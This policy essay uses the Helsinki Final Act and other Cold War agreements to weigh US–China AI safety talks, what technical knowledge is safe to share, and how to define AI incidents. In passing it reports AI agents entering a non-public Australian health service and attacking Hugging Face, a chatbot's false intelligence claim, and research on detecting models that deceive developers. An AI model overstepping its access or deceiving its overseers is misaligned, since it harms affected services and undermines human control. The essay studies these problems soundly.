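The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 is the best-known case of democracies giving an authoritarian government recognition it badly wanted. The conference behind it began as a Soviet proposal in the 1960s, according to the London Review of Books' *Heresy from Lesser Voices*. Moscow wanted the West to accept Europe's postwar borders, the division of Germany, and Soviet dominance of Eastern Europe.

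Thirty-five states signed the Helsinki Final Act on 1 August 1975. They promised to treat one another's frontiers as inviolable and to stay out of one another's internal affairs. But the text allowed states to change borders peacefully and by agreement, which West Germany had insisted on so that Germany could one day reunite. The United States still refused to recognise the Soviet annexation of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania.

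Many Americans saw the 1975 Helsinki Final Act as a surrender. *Jerry, Don't Go* (Snyder, 2009) finds that critics thought the United States had given away too much and asked for little in return. Opposition was strong in Congress and among Americans with roots in Eastern Europe. A Wall Street Journal editorial, which gave the article its title, urged President Gerald Ford not to attend the signing.

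The critics had reason to doubt that the Soviet Union would keep its side of the bargain, because the Helsinki Final Act was not a treaty and no court could enforce it. The signatories promised to respect freedom of thought, conscience, religion and belief, and confirmed "the right of the individual to know and act upon his rights". They also promised to make it easier for divided families to reunite and for people to travel, marry foreigners and obtain foreign newspapers.

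### How dissidents used the text

Soviet newspapers published the whole Act, so citizens could read what their government had promised. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and a small group of dissidents in Moscow set out to record violations. According to their founding statement, which appears in A Chronicle of Current Events' *Moscow Helsinki Group* (2024), they planned to ask foreign leaders for international commissions to check their reports. They hoped governments would consider these reports at the follow-up meetings the Act required. They also argued that humanitarian issues and the free flow of information were directly connected to international security.

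*New “Helsinki Group” Association, 1976* (A Chronicle of Current Events, 2017) records that KGB officers detained Orlov on the street within days and read him an official warning. Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, was also worried about the group's foreign contacts. He reported that Orlov had asked an American diplomat for official recognition of the group and wanted the United States to use the group's information at the next conference, in Belgrade. He added that the KGB was taking steps to compromise the members and end their activities.

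Similar groups formed in Ukraine and Lithuania that November, and later in Georgia and Armenia. In Czechoslovakia, more than 240 people signed Charter 77 in January 1977. They pointed out that their government had reaffirmed two UN human rights covenants at Helsinki and had since made them part of Czechoslovak law, and they asked it to obey that law. The playwright Václav Havel was one of their first spokesmen.

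The authorities responded with arrests. Orlov received a seven-year labour camp sentence in 1978, and the Moscow group's last three free members dissolved it in September 1982. Czechoslovakia imprisoned Havel several times. An observer in 1982 could reasonably have concluded that the Final Act's critics had been right.

### Why historians disagree about the effect

By the end of 1989 Havel was president of Czechoslovakia, and opinion of the Final Act had changed. Historians often call its influence the "Helsinki effect", after a 2001 book by the political scientist Daniel Thomas. Badalassi and Snyder, in *The CSCE and the End of the Cold War*, write that many historians think the diplomatic meetings that followed the Act influenced the collapse of the Soviet bloc, though some disagree. The Atlantic Council's *Fifty years later, the Helsinki process stands as a turning point* concludes that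 the recognition of borders proved a formality while the human rights promises lasted. Henry Kissinger, who had been dismissive of the negotiations, later withdrew his criticisms, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *The Helsinki Final Act*.

In *The Final Act*, Morgan (2018) rejects the usual description of the Helsinki Final Act as a trade of recognised borders for human rights commitments. He argues that the text set rules for changing the status quo rather than freezing it. The Kirk Center's sceptical review, also titled *The Final Act*, argues that he gives too much credit to ideas and too little to geopolitics.

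Sceptics are probably right that the Helsinki Final Act does not explain when Eastern Europe's communist governments changed. Czechoslovakia and Romania signed it but stayed repressive until 1989, and changed only after Mikhail Gorbachev had begun reforms in Moscow and made it clear that Soviet troops would not rescue other communist governments. But the Act helps to explain what dissidents asked for and why foreign governments kept hearing about them. It gave people in different countries the same list of promises to quote, and regular meetings where diplomats could raise them.

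### Values inside the agreement

The 1975 Helsinki Accords included human rights provisions, which the Soviet dissident Yuri Orlov could cite against his government. A Chinese lawyer could do nothing similar with a protocol on testing whether chatbots help people make viruses. Helsinki is therefore a poor precedent for AI talks that leave values out, though supporters of such talks sometimes cite it as proof that engagement does not strengthen dictatorships.

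The Helsinki Accords do not support strict linkage either. Western governments signed before Moscow had improved its conduct, and they kept the nuclear arms talks in a separate forum. Under a similar approach today, democracies would keep AI safety talks with Beijing narrow and seek written promises on human rights in other negotiations.

China might not react to such promises the way Eastern Europe did. In 1998 it signed one of the covenants that Charter 77 had relied on, but has never ratified it. In 2008, about 300 Chinese citizens published Charter 08, a call for democratic reform modelled partly on Charter 77. The government sentenced one of its main organisers, the writer Liu Xiaobo, to eleven years in prison, and he died in custody in 2017. The Chinese Communist Party has so far had no leader like Gorbachev, and it controls what its citizens read much more effectively than the Soviet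 government did in the 1980s.

### What this means for AI talks

Helsinki also shows that one agreement can affect different kinds of legitimacy in opposite ways. The West accepted the Soviet bloc's borders more fully than before, but the agreement also gave citizens grounds to criticise their rulers. For AI, it helps to separate three effects: support for a ruler at home, acceptance of a state abroad, and adoption of its rules by other countries.

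Technical AI talks are unlikely to add much to Xi's support at home. China's acceptance as a state is already secure, so the talks can't add much to that either, though Russia has more to gain.

The most plausible danger is that Chinese rules spread to other countries, and none of the studies above measured this. Related research described in Dartmouth's *Study* (2021) found that a leader's official visit raises that leader's approval in the host country. Americans may therefore have thought slightly better of Xi after his September visit, but that does not make Brazil or Kenya more likely to copy his rules on political content in chatbots.

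### A test of whether the rules spread

Researchers could test this by collecting AI strategies, laws and UN speeches from countries in neither camp and counting how many contain distinctively Chinese positions, such as an equal right to develop AI whatever a country's "social system". They could also record when each country joined a Chinese-led AI body, then compare both before and after US–China talks.

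A simple comparison would mislead, because China's influence may be growing for other reasons. The researchers could therefore also track Chinese positions on a subject that the talks do not cover, such as state control of the internet. The estimated effect of the talks would be:

effect = (AI after − AI before) − (internet after − internet before)

Suppose the share of governments using China's wording on AI rose from 10% to 25%, while the share using its wording on the internet rose from 10% to 20%. The talks might then account for 5 points of the 15-point rise on AI, which is the difference between the two rises. Even that estimate would be too high if cheap Chinese models had made China's views on AI more attractive over the same period.

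The dates also make comparison difficult, because Xi announced his Global AI Governance Initiative only two weeks before the Bletchley summit, leaving almost no pre-summit period in which to track some of its phrases. The long gap in official talks after May 2024 is more useful. If talks help Chinese rules to spread, adoption should have slowed during the gap and picked up after the governments agreed in May 2026 to resume them.

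WAICO's membership is rough initial evidence on this question. At least 37 of its 38 founding members had signed by the end of July 2026, seven weeks before the first session of the AI dialogue, so the session cannot have persuaded them to join. The May announcement could have influenced some, but China had been recruiting since July 2025, when there were no official AI talks.

No published study appears to have made the full comparison. Wang's work on BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation shows where the Chinese phrases appear, but not whether talks with Washington helped them spread. The Bletchley and Geneva meetings are long past, but researchers could still record what undecided governments currently say about AI, before the new dialogue has had much time to influence them.

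## Which AI safety topics can be shared at acceptable cost

A meeting that does nothing for Beijing's standing could still give Chinese engineers useful technical knowledge. Knowing how to make a model safer often also helps engineers make it more capable, or more obedient to a censor. Keeping cooperation on catastrophic risk separate from politics therefore requires limiting what technical work is shared as well as what is on the agenda.

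Cooperation on catastrophic AI risk is easier to separate from wider AI governance on some topics than on others. A government can warn another about a runaway AI system without explaining how its own models work. But if it explains how to train a model that never gives forbidden answers, the other government will decide which answers to forbid.

### Where Chinese and American documents agree

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) looks for common ground in documents each country wrote for its own companies and officials. It covers 44 documents collected in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American, from governments, standards bodies, legal scholars and AI companies. It excludes international declarations because they might have been written to please foreign audiences.

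Researchers read each document line by line in its original language and picked out 430 passages. They labelled each passage by the risk or AI governance method it discussed. Two of them then separately judged how far the two countries agreed on each subject, and resolved any differences between their judgments by discussion.

| Agreement | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users told too little; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies and experts |
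| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; opaque reasoning; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; registration; labels on AI content; model evaluations; simulated attacks |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on inputs; liability; pilot schemes |

China and the United States agree most strongly on ordinary product quality, rather than on catastrophic risk. They often meant different things by dangerous capabilities. A Chinese state-linked institute tested whether models would help with hazardous chemicals, but classed this as "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. In the American documents, the question was how much more an attacker could do with a model than with an internet search. Chinese evaluations generally focused more on politically sensitive content.

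Siddiqui and colleagues still put dangerous capabilities first among their recommendations. They want the two governments to discuss which capabilities to test for, where to set red lines, and how to keep powerful models from terrorists and criminals. They would send reliability and robustness to technical standards bodies, and labels for AI-generated content to an industry group. They would leave newer ideas, such as registering models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, to unofficial dialogues.

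The sample is dated. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from an order by President Biden that Trump has since rescinded. China's official safety framework now covers nuclear, biological and chemical misuse, so agreement on those dangers may have grown. The study also measures agreement rather than the value of talks, as its authors acknowledge, and two governments may have most to gain from discussing a danger that one of them has barely considered.

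### What a country could lose

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines the risks of cooperation in four areas. It considers whether joint work would advance frontier AI in general, help a rival catch up, expose secrets, or give a hostile partner a chance to do damage. It concludes that research on verification and on shared protocols is less risky than work on infrastructure or evaluations.

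Verification here means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a company used to train it. A tool that confirms a number the developer already knows is unlikely to improve anyone's model. The paper compares this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let foreign aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. But inspectors in a data centre might learn about its hardware and security, and a partner who helped write the tool could hide a flaw in it and use that flaw to cheat. The paper suggests developing such tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

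Protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident. They mostly record what both sides already know, so sharing them reveals little, but governments sometimes bend international standards to favour their own companies. Shared infrastructure is riskier because engineers can also use the computers and software to build stronger models.

Evaluations are hard to share safely because they can help the recipient build more capable models. To find out whether a model is dangerous, testers have to elicit its best performance, and their techniques for doing so can also improve the model in ordinary use. Telling a model to "think step by step" began as one such technique. A good test of hacking ability also lets a developer measure progress towards a model that hacks better. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) adds that engineers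 could train a model on the test itself.

This complicates the case for technical exchange, because comparing tests is central to the proposals by MacCarthy and Schonander and by Knight and Singer. Officials can reduce the problem by comparing results and general methods while withholding the questions and tricks. A rival learns little about how to build a model from hearing that it made novices twice as successful at a laboratory task. But each side has less reason to believe the other's result when the other reveals less about its method.

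Bucknall and colleagues rely on reasoning and historical examples, and they did not measure how much any past exchange had helped a rival. The two studies are also not independent, since Saad Siddiqui co-led both. Bucknall and colleagues do report that since 2017, American researchers have had more co-authors from China than from any other country on AI safety papers. Much of what officials might share is therefore already published, and a dialogue adds risk only through what it reveals beyond that.

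### Why a method for refusing also serves a censor

Neither study counts help with censorship or surveillance as a separate cost, but it belongs on the list for anyone who wants to keep political values out of the talks.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a common way to shape a model's behaviour. The model writes several answers, people rate them, and training makes the kinds of answer they preferred more likely. Training uses the ratings but not the reasons for them, and RAND points out that the method works as well for Communist Party ideology as for freedom and equality.

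Filters work in a similar way. Engineers label thousands of requests as allowed or forbidden, train a second model to tell them apart, and choose a score above which the system refuses to answer. A censor could use the same method by changing only the labelled examples.

The most valuable knowledge is how to make refusals hold when users try to get around them. Standard jailbreaks nearly always worked on DeepSeek's models in the tests that Knight and Singer cite, and similar tricks may let a Chinese user get a censored model to give a banned account of history. If American engineers taught DeepSeek how to make its models resist jailbreaks, fewer terrorists would get weapon recipes, but fewer Chinese citizens would be able to read banned history. The engineers could not produce the first effect without the second.

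More specific material is less useful to a censor but can be more dangerous if other people misuse it. A list of the questions a weapon maker would need to ask has no political use, but it could guide someone who wanted to build the weapon. Such detailed lists therefore need limits, and so do general methods, because a censor could use them.

### The locks on nuclear weapons

RAND compares AI safety methods to permissive action links, locks that stop anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for these locks with the Soviet Union. An unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too, and the early designs were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

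American officials later decided not to share the technology with Pakistan. They feared that firmer control over its weapons would lead Pakistan's leaders to keep them closer to readiness, raising the total risk. RAND sees the same problem in AI, because "seatbelts and brakes" can encourage people to drive faster. An army that trusted its AI systems more might use them in more places.

Whether a shared safety method reduces accidents depends on how much the use of AI grows. Suppose an army has 100 AI systems and each has a 1% chance of causing a serious accident in a year. The army can expect one accident a year. If a shared safety method halves that chance but leads the army to deploy 300 systems, it can expect 1.5. Such a method increases expected accidents whenever the number of systems more than doubles. These figures are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

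The argument also cannot hold everywhere, because it would then count against safety improvements at home. It is strongest for military systems, where more use brings new dangers to the other side, and much weaker for a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people already use.

Withholding a method may not achieve much either, since skilled Chinese researchers would probably discover it in time. RAND accepts this but thinks a lead of even a few months could matter. It prefers to discuss subjects such as incident reporting and risk management, and notes that Americans could learn from China, whose AI regulations already require incident reports. Paxton (2026), of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, warns that Beijing may see exclusion itself as a threat if Americans describe AI as a technology that could end humanity and then lock China out of it.

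### Six candidates

The table shows how these costs apply to six topics officials could discuss. The verdicts assume that the partner is China and that China may use whatever it learns for any purpose.

| Topic | Main cost | Use to censors or police | Verdict and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | May reveal a weakness | None without users' names | Share: both sides need the warning and it contains no method |
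| Human control of nuclear launch | Very low for a pledge, high for details of command systems | None | Share the pledge: it reveals no designs |
| Screening for biological misuse | Lists of dangerous questions could guide an attacker | High if screening uses personal data | Share results and broad categories: filters and user records have other uses |
| Evaluation methods | Testers' tricks can improve a model | Low for general methods | Share selectively: weapons and hacking tests reveal too much |
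| Verification tools | Inspections may expose secrets; tools may contain hidden flaws | Moderate if a state uses them to watch its own citizens' computing | Develop in public: outsiders can check for flaws |
| Training methods that shape behaviour | Better and more widely used models | High | Do not share beyond published work: the method serves any set of values |

Countries give up almost nothing by making the nuclear pledge, but its benefit is disputed. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* reviews Cold War crises, including a false alarm in September 1983, and argues that an AI system trained on the doctrines of the time might have decided to launch. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that the danger is remote for now. Even if that is right, the pledge is worth keeping because countries give up so little. Proving that no AI system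 has a part in launch decisions would go further than the pledge, but it would require each country to reveal some of its best-kept secrets.

There is a good case for comparing test results on biological screening, but the screening itself is harder to separate from politics. Paxton describes a case from a September 2026 report by Anthropic in which its model, Claude, gave a user information that could have contributed to a bioweapon. The company's filters did not block it because the research had legitimate uses and was explicitly about weakening a pathogen.

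Because the purpose of a request can be hard to tell from its wording, Anthropic also looked at who was asking. It considered the user's country, whether their institution was credible, and whether they had hidden their identity or location. Those signals may well help catch more attackers, but a police force would want the same information about a dissident. Chinese officials would also object to any shared standard that treated a Chinese address as suspicious. American and Chinese experts could agree on which pathogens deserve the most caution, but they should leave out user profiling.

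The conclusion about training methods is the hardest to accept, because alignment is the safety work that bears most directly on loss of control. MacCarthy and Schonander include alignment in the talks they propose. Officials could still discuss how to detect a model that deceives its developers, or compare cases in which training failed. Describing a failure usually helps a rival less than sharing a working method, though a good engineer can learn from it.

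### What scientists have agreed unofficially

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior scientists from China and the West. IDAIS lists meetings in Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in July 2025. Participants in the Shanghai meeting included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao.

At the Beijing meeting, the scientists agreed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, deceive its developers or regulators, help build weapons of mass destruction, or carry out serious cyberattacks on its own. These red lines are much more precise than a promise to cooperate on "AI safety", and Chinese and American engineers could both try to test whether a system crosses them. They do not cover how governments use AI systems that comply with them.

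IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), known as the Venice statement, called for emergency preparedness, independent audits and research on verification. It also asked developers to show their own governments that their systems would not cross the red lines. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reports that the scientists were willing to see countries enforce this on each other, for example by making market access depend on meeting global standards. Such enforcement goes well beyond parallel action, and neither Washington nor Beijing has accepted anything like it.

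Scientists who attend such meetings already want to cooperate, and they cannot commit their governments. Their agreement is good evidence that the technical terms can be translated without losing their meaning, but weak evidence that officials will adopt them. It has still given officials a draft to start from. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a later expert list, adds secure facilities for evaluating models and ways to assess the risk of losing control of AI. Such facilities might let one country test another's model without either seeing the other's secrets.

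### What the incident channel still lacks

Incident warnings pass the cost tests most easily, and the United States and China have agreed to exchange them. In November Bessent promised prompt notice of serious incidents involving either country's models, but EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* reports that he gave no starting date or procedure. Neither government has said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would count as an incident.

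The threshold matters because small incidents are common. Huxiu cites a British research group that had recorded 1,664 cases of AI systems acting out of control by August 2026, including 306 in July alone. At July's rate, a channel that reported every case would send about ten alerts a day, and officials would soon stop reading them.

*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* (Elmgren and Koh, 2026) proposes a high threshold, defining an incident as a single event in which an AI system endangers life or property and that requires an urgent, large-scale response. This would exclude a model that slowly became less reliable. It would probably also exclude a June 2026 case in which an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service (EconoTimes). Even the attack on Hugging Face might not qualify. Senator Maria Cantwell's proposed hotline would cover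 any major malfunction or loss of control that threatened either country's security (IANS, *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China*, 2026).

The American proposal in September used a similar test, covering incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). The main unsettled question, according to Huxiu, is who decides when a threat is that serious. If the sender decides alone, it can withhold anything embarrassing, but allowing the receiver to demand an explanation could let it use the channel to seek out secrets.

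A near miss in spring 2026 would have been hard to classify under any definition. According to a CNN report that Huxiu summarises, an American military analyst used a chatbot to examine a Chinese cargo ship, and the chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft were in the air and special forces were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter.

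No AI system had escaped human control, and people made every decision. Washington would have had little reason to tell Beijing about a raid it had called off. But if the raid had gone ahead, both governments would have needed to establish quickly that a software error had caused it. Godek and Elmgren propose handling military AI through existing defence channels, but China has closed several of those during disputes over Taiwan.

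Existing lines also have practical faults. Elmgren and Koh note that calls on the two defence ministries' telephone link need 48 hours' notice, and that American calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after the bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and an aircraft collision in 2001. They recommend a voluntary line between civilian agencies, limited to technical facts and used regularly between emergencies.

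Elmgren and Koh suggest the State Department and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation as American hosts, with China's foreign ministry and internet regulator as their counterparts. The regulator has the expertise and is close to senior leaders, but it is also China's chief online censor. Elmgren and Koh would have it take part as a state body rather than as a Communist Party office, which it also is, but the same people work for both. The best protection is a message format with no place for users' names or the content of their conversations.

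Elmgren and Koh would not use the line for disputes over who was responsible. That may be difficult, because the most important information in a warning is often that nobody ordered the attack, which the receiver can't check. Christopher LaRoche, cited by EconoTimes, worries that without shared rules for responding, one side could still mistake a technical accident for an attack. Officials could start by exchanging practice messages about an invented incident. Neither side would have to reveal secrets, and both would learn whether someone in Beijing and someone in Washington can answer a technical question in the middle of the night.

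## How rivals word agreements they understand differently

Rival governments often announce agreements that they understand differently, sometimes on purpose. They may put separate statements in one document, choose a phrase vague enough for both to accept, take matching steps without signing anything, or each publish their own account of what they agreed. If US and Chinese officials exchange practice warnings, they will soon learn whether they mean the same thing by an "AI incident".

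These methods can keep arguments about values out of an agreement, but they can also leave the two sides with different ideas of what they promised. One test is whether both would identify the same act as a breach.

### Separate statements in the Shanghai Communiqué

When President Nixon visited China in February 1972, the two countries had no diplomatic relations, and Washington still recognised the rival government on Taiwan as the government of China. Henry Kissinger had gone to Beijing the previous October with a conventional draft statement that stressed common ground. Premier Zhou Enlai rejected it and proposed that each side state its own views, including those the other disliked. Kissinger came to accept the idea, partly because it would show American allies that Nixon had not given up their interests.

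Much of the Shanghai Communiqué consists of passages that begin "The U.S. side stated" or "The Chinese side stated". The Americans declared their support for individual freedom, and the Chinese wrote that "the people want revolution". Nobody could reasonably claim that Nixon had endorsed revolution, because the text attributes that view to the Chinese side alone. The two governments then listed a few shared principles, including that neither should seek to dominate Asia and the Pacific.

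The two sides needed more careful wording on Taiwan. In the American passage, Washington "acknowledges that all Chinese on either side of the Taiwan Strait maintain" that there is one China and that Taiwan is part of it, and says it "does not challenge that position". Washington thus reported a Chinese belief without adopting it. The claim about "all Chinese" was not quite accurate, since many people on Taiwan wanted independence but could not safely ask for it under martial law.

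The Chinese text of the 1972 Shanghai Communiqué translated "acknowledges" as *renshi dao*, which roughly means "is aware" and commits Washington to no more than the English does. The 1979 communiqué that established diplomatic relations kept "acknowledges" in English, but the Chinese text used *chengren*, which can also mean "recognises". When senators asked about the difference, Deputy Secretary of State Warren Christopher told them that Washington regarded the English text as binding.

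Some of the promises in the 1972 communiqué were easy to check. Washington said it would eventually withdraw its forces from Taiwan, both governments could count the soldiers, and the last ones left in 1979. But the communiqué does not mention arms sales to Taiwan, and the two sides have never agreed about them. In a 1982 communiqué, Washington said it intended to reduce the sales gradually. Reagan privately made the reduction depend on China's continued commitment to a peaceful solution, while Beijing treats large sales as a violation. China stopped the nuclear arms control talks in 2024 over such sales.

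The Shanghai Communiqué was still a success, because it let the two governments work together against the Soviet Union while they put off a dispute that neither could settle.

### Phrases with two meanings

A vague shared phrase is quicker to negotiate than separate statements, because nobody has to write down the disagreement. After the Beijing summit of May 2026, both governments announced "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Neither government used "strategic stability" in the narrow sense it usually has in nuclear strategy, that neither side would gain by striking first.

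*China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compares the American and Chinese accounts of the agreement. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May based the relationship on "fairness and reciprocity" and concentrated on aircraft orders, farm exports and new boards for trade and investment. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said stability also meant keeping competition within "proper limits", respecting China's "core interests" and following the three US–China communiqués, beginning with the Shanghai Communiqué. Xi called Taiwan the "most important issue" in the relationship, but the American document did not mention it.

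By September, the Chinese list of summit results, published by Xinhua, described both sides as agreeing to a relationship based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity". The White House put only "fair and reciprocal" in the title of its document. The word "respect" could cause problems for Washington, since Wang had already said that China's core interests were among the things to respect.

Beijing and Washington mean different things by "strategic stability." A large arms sale to Taiwan would damage it as Beijing uses the term, but not as Washington does. Liu thinks the phrase may reduce the immediate danger while leaving both governments free to keep contesting the rules. One drawback is that American allies cannot tell what Trump has conceded.

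In May 1972 Nixon and Brezhnev signed a declaration of Basic Principles that their governments understood differently. It based US–Soviet relations on "peaceful coexistence" and rejected attempts to gain "unilateral advantage". Soviet doctrine treated peaceful coexistence as compatible with support for revolutionary movements abroad. When Soviet weapons and Cuban troops helped one side win power in Angola in 1975–76, American officials accused Moscow of breaking the principles. Soviet officials denied that the principles had ever covered such wars. The declaration had not prevented the quarrel, and it left each side feeling that the other had gone back on its word.

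### Matching steps in 1991

Governments can avoid disputes over shared wording by announcing their own steps and asking a rival to match them, without a written agreement. On 27 September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove short-range nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He asked the Soviet Union to match these steps but did not wait for an answer. A treaty could have taken years, and Bush feared losing track of Soviet warheads as the Soviet Union broke up.

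Gorbachev announced similar steps on 5 October, and Russian president Boris Yeltsin added to them in January 1992. By one common estimate, the two sides withdrew about 17,000 weapons. Bush and Gorbachev had specified which types of weapon they would remove and from where, so officials in both capitals would have recognised a nuclear artillery shell left in Germany as a broken promise. Neither leader had to explain what he thought nuclear weapons were for or comment on the other's political system.

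The initiatives included no inspections, and the two governments later disagreed about whether they were obligations. In 2004 Stephen Rademaker, a State Department official, complained that Russia had not fully carried out its commitments. Russia's foreign ministry replied that these had been gestures of goodwill.

The 1991 initiatives are the closest precedent for what Sheehan calls "AI safety in parallel". They suggest that the method works best for precautions each side wants to take anyway, because a government that changes its mind can say it had no obligation to the other.

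### Two accounts of the 2015 cyber accord

In 2015 the United States and China reached an understanding on commercial hacking without signing a joint document. Presidents Obama and Xi announced it in Washington on 25 September, and each government published its own list of results. Both lists included the promise that neither government would carry out or knowingly support online theft of trade secrets and other intellectual property to give its companies a competitive advantage. The two sides also agreed to hold regular ministerial meetings and set up a hotline.

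The evidence on compliance is mixed. In June 2016 the American security company FireEye reported on 72 groups that it suspected of operating from China. Their break-ins had fallen sharply, but the fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the accord. FireEye also pointed to Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces and to American pressure, including criminal charges against five Chinese officers in May 2014. The accord therefore probably reinforced a change already under way.

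The accord did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond its terms. A month later, American prosecutors charged two men with hacking technology companies in association with Chinese intelligence. Beijing denied the accusation.

The identical wording helped because neither government could say it had promised something different, but whether a theft broke the accord depended on its motive. Earlier in 2015, American officials had discovered that hackers had taken the personnel records of more than 20 million people. That theft would not have broken the accord, since a spy agency would want the records for its own work. The theft of a jet engine design would be harder to judge, because the design could help both an air force and a state-owned manufacturer. Washington would have to prove that China took it for commercial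 gain, which Beijing could always deny.

### The American statement on heavy missiles

Governments can also go on interpreting an agreement differently after one of them writes down its own reading. In the SALT I talks, the Americans wanted to stop the Soviet Union from replacing its light missiles with heavy ones. The two sides agreed not to convert launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but could not agree on how big a missile had to be to count as heavy.

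On 26 May 1972, the day Nixon and Brezhnev signed the agreement, the American delegation issued its own statement saying it would count a missile as heavy if it was "significantly greater" in volume than the largest light missile then in service. Kissinger told members of Congress that the Soviets could not substitute anything bigger than that missile.

The Soviet delegation had never accepted the definition of a heavy missile. In the mid-1970s Moscow began deploying the SS-19, which had about one and a half times the volume of the largest earlier light missile. Some Americans called this cheating, but a State Department review in 1978 accepted that the deployment broke no agreement. SALT II contained a joint definition. By then the SS-19 was in service, so the negotiators used it as the upper limit for light missiles.

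The separate statements in the Shanghai Communiqué worked because each side described its own position, whereas the statement on heavy missiles failed because the Americans tried to use it to limit what the Soviet Union could do.

### Lima and the nuclear pledge

The oldest and clearest of the US–China texts on AI dates from the Lima meeting in November 2024, when, in the White House account, Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese account made the same point. *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a report by China's state broadcaster CCTV, repeated it almost two years later without qualification, along with a promise to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The pledge has therefore outlasted a change of American president, at least in what Beijing tells its own public.

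Both governments would surely call it a breach if a computer launched a nuclear missile without a human decision. They might disagree about a system that recommended a strike to a commander who had two minutes to approve it. The Lima wording covers only the decision itself, whereas the Biden administration had promised in its 2022 review of nuclear policy to keep a human involved in actions critical to "informing" a president's decision as well as carrying it out.

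The two leaders also endorsed "AI for good for all" in Lima, a goal so broad that it is hard to imagine an act that would breach it. Beijing likes this phrase, though a UN agency has long used "AI for Good" as the name of a conference.

### "Super intelligence" in Washington, "AI" in Beijing

The American and Chinese statements from the Washington summit of September 2026 are nearly identical. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. In the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 25 September, the two countries established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on "risks and benefits" and agreed to set up a channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese statement uses the terms "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents" instead. The next exchange is scheduled "by" November in the American text and "in" November in the Chinese one. The sentences are otherwise so similar that officials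 almost certainly negotiated them. Xi had also spoken of exchanging views on "risks and benefits" when he met Trump the day before the *Fact Sheet*.

Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the technology sound fake. On 29 September, according to CCTV, he ordered the US government to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Chinese texts do not support that claim. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the English notice of the agreement, uses "artificial intelligence" throughout.

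In Shenzhen two months later, Beijing got around the difference in wording by letting each leader keep his own terms, as in the Shanghai Communiqué. In Xinhua's fuller Chinese account of the meeting, Trump calls for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence", while Xi talks about artificial intelligence. The English version leaves out Trump's remark.

This difference is mostly branding, since Trump's order uses the new name for the same technology. But AI researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than people at almost everything. Without a one-line definition, a future official could read the American text that way and conclude that the channel did not cover the models of 2026, including the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

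More importantly, neither government promised in these texts to send a warning, let alone by a deadline. ABC News described the Chinese statement as a single page, light on details. It is unclear whether the channel even exists. Kevin Rudd, whom CCTV identified as the global president of the Asia Society, said around the start of October that he understood it was already operating, but Bessent did not confirm this in his November speech. If one government kept quiet about a serious incident, the other could complain but could not point to a broken promise.

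A deadline for reporting AI incidents is hard to word because two governments may start counting from different events. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian health statistics service. OpenAI noticed in August and told Australia on 10 September. If the service had been Chinese, officials in Beijing might have counted the delay from June, while officials in Washington might have counted it from the day OpenAI told them.

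The American wording also does not tie the AI dialogue to trade, but China's commerce ministry puts it under the trade consultations, according to Global Times. Beijing could therefore stop the AI sessions along with the trade talks and say it had kept its word.

### Shenzhen and military decisions

The American and Chinese accounts of the Shenzhen meeting differ much more. AsiaOne quotes a television interview in which Bessent described the understanding on military AI. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", then that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and later that "no major military operation" should start without a human.

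A promise about any military decision covers more than a promise about major operations. If a warship's automated gun fired at an incoming missile without waiting for an order, that would break the first promise but probably not the second. Bessent also did not explain what counts as involvement. A general who approved a campaign on Monday would have been involved in it, even if software chose every target for the rest of the week.

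Xinhua's English readout and the longer Chinese version both omit this understanding. They mention human control only as something Xi said the two countries "should" ensure. The only action the two sides agreed to take, according to the Chinese version, was to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability".

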